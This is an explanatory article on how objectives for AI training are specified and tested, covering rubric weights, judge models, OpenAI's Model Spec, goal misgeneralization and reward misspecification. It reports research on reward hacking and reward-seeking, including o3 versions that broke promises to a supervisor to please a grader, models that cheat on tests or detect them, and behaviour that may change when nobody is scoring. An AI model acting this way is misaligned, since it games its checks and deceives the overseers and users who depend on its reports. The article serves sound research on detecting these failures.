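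One of their rubrics concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. It has two Essential criteria, three Important ones, one Optional and one Pitfall, and the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose fails an Essential criterion, but if it meets the other six it scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives the right dose but leaves out two Important explanations scores 0.74. The answer with the wrong dose therefore scores higher, even though the instructions for writing the rubrics say that missing an Essential criterion makes an answer invalid.

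A judge that weighs the criteria itself can treat the wrong dose as decisive, but it may not, because its instructions are only to consider all the criteria together and to give lower scores to answers that violate several.

The researchers tested the medical model on HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the science model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions. Letting the judge weigh the criteria gave the best results overall. It raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle and hard to tune. Fixed weights are easier to interpret, though, so the choice may depend on the application.

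This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The fixed sum used yes-or-no judgements, so an answer that almost met a criterion could get no credit for it, while the overall rating could give partial credit. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and HealthBench, so some of the improvement on HealthBench may reflect how that model grades. The GPQA-Diamond questions have fixed answers, so the smaller gain on them is more convincing.

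Further experiments tested the criteria themselves, using 1,000 HealthBench conversations that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
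| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics written without a reference answer did hardly better than giving the judge the reference answer and no rubric. Much of the benefit therefore came from the expert knowledge in the criteria. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so including the less important criteria mattered more than labelling them.

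### When the weights on the criteria matter

Qian, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the weights alone in *From Structure to Validity* (October 2026). They kept the criteria and the judge's verdict on each one fixed, and changed only how the verdicts were combined into a total. They checked how often the better of two answers had the higher total.

| Way of combining the verdicts | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
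|---|---|---|
| Importance scores from 1 to 5 as weights | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Weights applied level by level, with criteria grouped in a tree | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| A published reweighting scheme | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| The same scheme, applied within the tree | 72.5% | 71.3% |

No method was consistently better, and the largest gap was about two points. Changing the criteria made a bigger difference. The researchers' own method builds a rubric by splitting broad criteria into narrower ones and testing these on sample answers. On five of six sets of comparisons, its rubrics were 3.7 to 7.0 points more accurate than those a model wrote from the prompt alone. On three of the six, the simpler rubrics were less accurate than using no rubric.

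These figures measure how well a judge picks the better answer, and the gains were smaller when the rubrics were used for training. Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 38.1% on HealthBench before training and 38.9% after training with the improved rubrics. The experiment is therefore better evidence about judging than about what a trained model will do. But its result is consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' result without importance labels, and with Fan and colleagues' finding that importance weights made rankings no more accurate overall.

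For example, suppose the delivery robot's rubric has two criteria, at least 5 parcels an hour and at most 2 bumps an hour, with positive weights w₁ and w₂. Fast meets only the first criterion and earns w₁, and Careful meets only the second and earns w₂. Moderate meets both and earns w₁ + w₂, so it scores highest whatever the weights are. The designer made the important choices by setting the thresholds at 5 and 2. If the first threshold were 8 parcels an hour, Fast would still earn w₁ but the other two would each earn w₂, so Fast would win only if w₁ were greater than w₂.

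With a vaguer criterion such as "only occasional bumps", the judge makes that choice. Judges can misapply even detailed criteria. Qian and colleagues took answers that met every criterion and edited each one so that it broke exactly one. When judging the criteria separately, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged the broken criterion and no others in only 27% of cases, and Llama 3.1 405B in 34%. Telling the judges which broader topics each criterion belonged to raised these figures to 31% and 37%.

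### How the choice of judge changes the result

If the judge weighs the criteria, replacing the judge can change the objective even though the words stay the same. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics with five different judges. The model scored 25.7% on HealthBench before training and between 29.6% and 33.9% afterwards, depending on the judge. The 4.3-point difference between the best and worst judges was about as large as the 3.9-point gain from training with the worst judge. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%.

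Some judges also encouraged very long answers. In a test that cut answers off after about 4,000 characters, 4% of the untrained model's answers reached that length. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% did, and the model's score fell from 26.6% to 20.8%. The cut-off probably caused much of this fall, since every trained model scored at least 29.6% when it had room to finish. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the developer had to add a numerical penalty on length to correct for how the judge applied the written objective. The penalty more than halved the average answer length and raised the score slightly, from 29.6% to 31.4%.

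Averaging two judges' ratings did not solve the problem. The resulting model scored 30.7%, between the scores from each judge alone. When the researchers also ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 34.7%, compared with 36.4% for their best method. Disagreement between judges can reveal an ambiguous criterion, but two judges may also misread a criterion in the same way.

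### Training a model to follow written principles

Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics each cover a single question, but a company with a general-purpose model needs principles that apply to requests nobody has foreseen. OpenAI publishes its principles in the *Model Spec*, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* begins with an overview meant mainly for human readers, and the rest consists of direct instructions to the model.

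OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first of these the foundation, but gives none of them a numerical weight.

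The five values can conflict. An honest answer may help someone do harm, and respecting a person's choices may mean helping with a bad one. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that such conflicts are frequent and that a document like this is necessarily about trade-offs.

The Spec resolves conflicts partly by ranking the sources of instructions, which OpenAI calls the chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. This works more like a set of constraints than a weighted sum, because no benefit to a user, however large, justifies crossing one of OpenAI's boundaries.

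Principles also have different levels. A user can explicitly override a user-level principle, and context alone can override a guideline, which is a weaker default. The October revision moved the principle about controlling side effects from the highest level, root, to the user level. thezvi regrets the move, but reports the AI model Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

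Suppose a model that follows the Spec runs the delivery robot. Bumps are a side effect of delivering parcels, so the designer, as its user, could tell it to accept more of them within OpenAI's safety boundaries. The chain of command determines who may decide about bumps, but not how many count as "occasional".

To do that, the model has to interpret the request in context. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of the Spec's examples, in which a user asks for help comparing job offers. The model may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states these assumptions and lets the user correct them. The robot could likewise report that it is taking "occasional" to mean two bumps an hour. The designer could then approve or change that number without having to think of one in advance.

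Examples like this also teach a model how to handle trade-offs, but only if they are hard enough. thezvi criticises many of the new ones because several considerations all support the same answer. An example in which the robot refuses to knock someone over to save two seconds would have this flaw. Almost any reading of the principles gives that answer, so the example would not teach the robot how many light bumps an extra parcel is worth.

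CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as a written set of principles that guides the models' behaviour and makes the values behind it more transparent. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Rules make it easier to check whether a model did the right thing in the cases they cover. Character may be a better guide where no rule applies, but it makes the model's trade-offs harder for outsiders to predict.

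OpenAI's revision also replaces some fixed rules with the model's interpretation. It drops most of the detailed style guidance, because the right style depends on the user, and treats feedback and context as evidence of what each user prefers. Objectivity is an exception. According to Infobae, users and developers can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference just from what it thinks the person wants to hear. This rules out the kind of flattery that GPT-4o learned in April 2025.

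### How the principles enter training

A developer has to build its principles into a model's training, because publishing them does not change the model. OpenAI wrote in its *LLM Specification*, an early draft from 2024, that it planned to use the text as guidelines for researchers and data labellers creating RLHF data.

With RLHF, the written principles reach the model only through the labellers' choices between answers. If two principles conflict, the labellers decide which matters more in each case, and the reward model turns their decisions into a score. Inconsistent choices, biases that labellers share and over-optimisation can all distort the result, however carefully the company wrote the principles.

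OpenAI is exploring ways to train models to learn the Spec's values and understand its specific principles, according to Infobae. CNA reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. The Spec is therefore stronger evidence of what the company wants than of what its models do. CNA also notes that OpenAI revised the Spec after disclosing that an autonomous agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

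A published text lets outsiders argue about the trade-offs, which is difficult with a list of weights. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. Their views largely agreed with its Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. However, people who agree on a principle can still disagree about a particular case. Everyone in the delivery robot's building might accept "occasional" bumps but disagree about how many that allows.

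### Whether people find goals easier to state than rewards

Stating an objective in words seems easier than assigning numbers, especially for people who don't build AI systems. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested a related idea in *Goals vs. Rewards* by comparing goals with rewards. To state a goal, participants marked which facts on a list of six or seven, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", should be true at the end, rather than writing free text. To state a reward, they filled in a table with a score for taking each action while each fact was true.

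The main study had 30 participants, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Half watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger, then wrote a goal and a reward for each. A reward was correct if an agent that maximised it would behave as in the video. The other half read a goal or reward that was already written and chose which of three videos matched it.

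Only 17.8% of the goals were correct, compared with 46.7% of the rewards, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier to get right. The most common mistake was to include a fact that was true only partway through the task. For example, a goal that requires the robot both to be holding the suitcase and to have put it down is impossible to meet. Participants were describing the steps of the task, which is easier to do with a reward because it can give points along the way.

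Two follow-up studies removed most of this difference.

| Task | Participants | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Writing, with videos that showed when facts became false | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Writing, one task, with scores for facts only | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 93.3% | 91.1% |

In the first follow-up, the two methods differed by one answer out of 15, a sample too small to show that they are equal. Still, none of the four comparisons gives much support to the common assumption that people specify goals more accurately.

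Participants nevertheless preferred goals. In the main writing study, 87% found them easier. Writing a goal took an average of 82 seconds, compared with 149 for a reward, and participants rated the mental workload at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. However, they made more mistakes with the method they preferred.

These non-experts did about as well with rewards as the trained participants in Booth and colleagues' Hungry Thirsty experiment, where 53% failed to encode the task. But their tasks were much simpler. Nothing happened by chance, and the agents could not get stuck in loops, so no participant could mistakenly reward an agent for drinking forever.

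The goals in the study could not have expressed the delivery robot's limit either, because they could refer only to a few facts that are true or false at the end, not to a count of bumps over an hour. Free text can express the limit. It would probably also avoid the participants' most common mistake, since a language model can recognize that "pick up the suitcase and leave it by the door" describes two steps in order. However, Rani and colleagues point out that the model still has to translate the sentence into an objective, and that people's sentences may not contain enough information for this.

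## Testing whether the trained agent pursues the stated objective

Even an objective that ranks every behaviour correctly doesn't determine what the delivery robot will do in a new building. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well in the situations the agent encounters. Two aims that lead to the same behaviour in those situations earn the same score, so the score can't determine which one the agent learns.

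Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a behavioral selection model in which a pattern becomes more common the more it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, though how likely the pattern was to begin with also matters. Redwood uses "motivation" to predict what a system does, without claiming that anything inside the system resembles a human motive. "Aim" has the same limited sense here.

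Suppose that in training every customer waits at the far end of a corridor. An agent that goes to the customer and an agent that goes to the end of the corridor both earn 10 points a trip. Doubling the weight on deliveries raises both scores to 20, and no other weight would make one score higher than the other. If one customer in ten waits somewhere else, going to the end of the corridor averages only 9 points, so training rewards going to the customer more.

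### The coin experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the agent that ignored a coin and went to the coin's old location. In the game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was at the right-hand end and was the only source of reward, worth 10. More of the same training is unlikely to help. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), used 100,000 different levels and 200 million time steps, but the coin was on the right in every level.

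More varied training helped. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. Agents trained this way then found coins anywhere in a level, although the reward had not changed.

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal for only part of its training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trained an agent to find cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of runs and anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. It learned to go straight to the cheese only later. A designer who stopped training early would have had an agent that went to the corner.

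### When more capable agents do worse

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but when a reward is slightly wrong, the error may do no harm until an agent is capable enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward, with the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and then scored the agents on the true reward. In general, larger networks scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one.

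| Flaw in the written reward | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right terms, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing terms | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, but only in part of the area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One abrupt fall occurred when the reward for cars merging onto a motorway used average speed instead of average journey time. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and a tenth is about to join. If it merges, all ten slow to 25 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine travel at 30 and the average speed is 27, even though the tenth car never arrives. In the simulation, larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, while smaller ones learned to merge.

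The one harmful set of weights gave too small a penalty for changing lanes. Wrong weights caused harm less often than wrong terms, but Pan and colleagues chose the nine cases, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Network size is also only one measure of capability, and training time is another. In Riverraid, giving too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on a reward with this flaw, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

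Testing a small agent may therefore not reveal problems that a larger one would have. Checking that the two rewards usually rise and fall together is also not enough, since they were strongly correlated in most of these cases. Pan and colleagues suggest comparing each new policy with a trusted one of moderate ability and investigating any that behaves very differently.

### Models that follow the grader

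Moving the coin works because the two aims then earn different scores. But an agent that did whatever the grader rewards would score well wherever the coin was. The grader is whatever scores the agent's work, such as a program that tests its code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves like one that follows the developer's intentions.

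The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two by making the grader and another authority disagree. They train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the measure is

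gap = share in style A when the grader prefers A − share in style A when users prefer A

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over users, and a negative gap means the reverse. The comparison needs both because a model that learned only what the grader wants might infer that users want the same thing. As a check, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three.

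They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while choices between the other authorities changed little. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
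|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This gap is more informative than the separate rates because both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty. The rates also don't describe the o3 that the public used, because these versions had no safety training. In a separate comparison, a model trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

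The effect may not be general. A student on a training course tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

### How a trait can spread without being rewarded

Højmark and colleagues measured a tendency that nobody had set out to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how this can happen. Let s measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω (omega) be the factor by which one training update changes that response's probability. If s is fixed for each response, then

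change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if responses with the trait tend to become more likely. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose the delivery robot stays near the left-hand wall in 40% of its runs, and an update makes those runs 1.15 times as likely and all the others 0.9 times as likely. The share of runs near the wall rises to 0.4 × 1.15 = 46%, even if the reward has no term for walls and the robot scored well in those runs for some other reason.

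Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. With four options, copying a hint that is right half the time yields twice the average reward of guessing, so a model that is bad at arithmetic can get more reward by copying.

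Teun van der Weij and co-authors study the same question in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and training methods. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work in many environments.

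The toy model in *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, helps to explain why. Suppose there is enough computing power for 1,000 training runs. With two environments, a skill useful in only one gets up to 500 runs of practice. With 100 environments, it gets at most ten. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can get practice in all 1,000 runs if it carries over from one environment to another. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well, so a strategy that works everywhere need not be reward-seeking.

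Variety fixed the problem in the coin experiment because the wrong aim scored worse in some of the new environments. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the grader scores well in all of them, so adding more may only give it more practice.

The problem can arise however the designer produced the reward. A reward-seeking robot trained with hand-set weights would avoid the bumps its sensor records. One trained on people's comparisons would do what looks good to the raters, and one trained with a rubric would try to satisfy the judge model. Any of these robots could behave differently once it concluded that nobody was scoring it.

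### Evidence that rewards still work

Rewards can still affect behaviour broadly. OpenAI added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health. The model was harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts or further training, but it followed helpful instructions as well as before. OpenAI presents the traits as a starting point for research, not as an answer to which values AI should have.

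Cheating has also become rare in some recent models. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan found in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of its tests and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, but several other companies' models cheated in more than 10%. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that reward-seeking or similar aims will arise, partly because developers can change the training instructions so that following them honestly also earns a high reward.

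These results are good evidence that training changes behaviour in situations like the tests, but weaker evidence of why it changes. A model that detected the tests and changed its behaviour to score well could produce the same results. The reason may not matter much for a parcel-moving robot whose work resembles its training, but it matters more for an agent that will meet unfamiliar situations or work without supervision.

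### Testing the reward and the training

Before the robot starts work, its designer can run acceptance tests. The simplest is to measure outcomes that the reward leaves out, such as near misses, blocked doorways and how often people have to step aside. This can reveal a missing reward term, like those whose absence let humanoids in BIRD score well on the benchmark while flailing. Keeping some measures out of the reward is useful because training doesn't select directly for good results on them. For language models, Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking such traits throughout training. A model that copies hints would look 90% accurate if 90% of the hints were right, but its answers to a few questions with wrong hints would reveal the copying.

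The designer can then change each weight by a small amount, say 10% up and down, and retrain. The delivery robot would pass this test at w = 2 but not at w = 1.45, where a 10% increase takes it past the jump from Fast to Careful. Such sensitivity is a problem unless the designer can justify the weight that precisely. If even a large change to a weight has no effect, its reward term may be inactive, perhaps because the sensor behind it is broken. A weight-conditioned policy reduces the compute this test needs, provided that the policy has learned to respond to its weights.

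The next test repeats the training with other seeds and at least one other algorithm. A seed is the number that determines the computer's random choices, so changing it shows how much of the result was luck. Changing the algorithm can reveal a reward that is overfitted to the original algorithm. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a small language model chose its own reward after each answer. The 60 training runs started from the same model but produced different personalities, including one that praised its own answers as complete and worth full marks. A fixed reward should narrow the range, because the runs can't drift towards different scoring standards.

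There is no standard number of times to repeat the training. Vinitsky (2026) complains in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* that the field has no consistent statistical procedures for evaluating algorithms. If training produces a bad robot 45% of the time, five runs will still all succeed about 5% of the time. With a failure rate of 14%, 20 runs will all succeed about as often. Success in these tests is evidence that the reward and the training method work, but the designer still has to test the particular robot that will do the work.

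### Finding environments where the reward fails

To detect goal misgeneralisation, the designer should change whatever stayed the same in training when testing the agent. If every customer was at the end of a corridor, some test customers should be halfway along. If people always kept to the left, some should walk on the right. It is hard to know which of the many possible changes to try.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have a computer suggest them. Their method builds on inverse reward design, which treats the designer's weights as evidence that holds only for the environments the designer had in mind. It repeats four steps:

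1. The designer chooses weights that work in the environments seen so far.
2. The computer estimates how likely each possible set of true weights is, given that choice.
3. It searches a large collection of environments for the one where the designer's next choice should reduce this uncertainty the most.
4. The designer watches the behaviour there and revises the weights if it is wrong.

For the delivery robot, a choice of w = 2 in the first building mainly shows that the true weight is above 1.5, the threshold above which Careful wins. Suppose any value from 1.5 to 3.5 is still plausible. On a new floor, a shortcut would allow 5 more parcels an hour but cause 2 more bumps, so it is worth taking only if w is below 2.5. The designer's reaction to the shortcut would rule out half the range. A floor where the behaviours tie at w = 1 would not narrow the range, because every plausible weight favours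 the same behaviour there.

He and Dragan tried this with a simulated car that had to merge into the left-hand lane. Its reward was a weighted sum of six terms. When a computer played the designer, their method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the densest traffic. Crowded roads were often poor tests because earlier versions of the reward already handled them. One revealing test was a road with only two other cars, where the simulated car crashed.

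They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to design rewards over four rounds with each of the three methods. They compared the results by counting how often the car failed seven checks for problems such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The checks were not part of the reward, because failing one is sometimes right, as when a driver brakes hard on seeing an accident. Rewards designed with He and Dragan's method led to the fewest failures in new environments. The experts also rated the car's behaviour as worse in the environments this method proposed than in those chosen for heavy traffic, which is the desired result because the method is meant to find failures.

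In some of the environments that the experts rated as most revealing, the car passed all seven checks. In several of these, it narrowly avoided a collision. Searching only for failed checks, which He and Dragan say is common in industry, would have missed these environments.

The study used a simplified simulator in which the other cars drove at constant speed. The method also has to compute the best behaviour for many sets of weights in many candidate environments, which is impractical if each combination requires a full training run. Because it uses the best behaviour for the weights, it tests the reward, not the trained agent. It would detect no problem with the reward in CoinRun, so the designer also needs to run the trained agent in the environments the method proposes.

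### Putting the objectives in conflict

When a robot can deliver quickly without bumping into anyone, its behaviour reveals little about how it trades speed against bumps. The last test puts the two in conflict and varies what is at stake. Suppose a crowded shortcut allows one extra parcel but carries some chance of a bump. At w = 2, the shortcut is worth taking only if that chance is below 50%, because the expected penalty is 2 times the chance. If the robot keeps taking it until the chance reaches 80%, it is behaving as though w were 1/0.8 = 1.25. Training has then failed to produce the trade-off the designer specified, even if the robot's average results look acceptable.

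The designer should also test the agent where the objective differs from what the reward measures. One way is to offer the robot the same shortcut with its bump sensor switched off. If it bumps into things more often, it has learned to avoid recorded bumps rather than bumps in general.

Language models are harder to test because they may recognise the test. When Højmark and colleagues stated in a prompt that the grader and the users wanted different things, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Their invented documents are meant to keep the model from recognising the test, but each comparison requires training two more copies of the model, on about 20 million tokens per copy.
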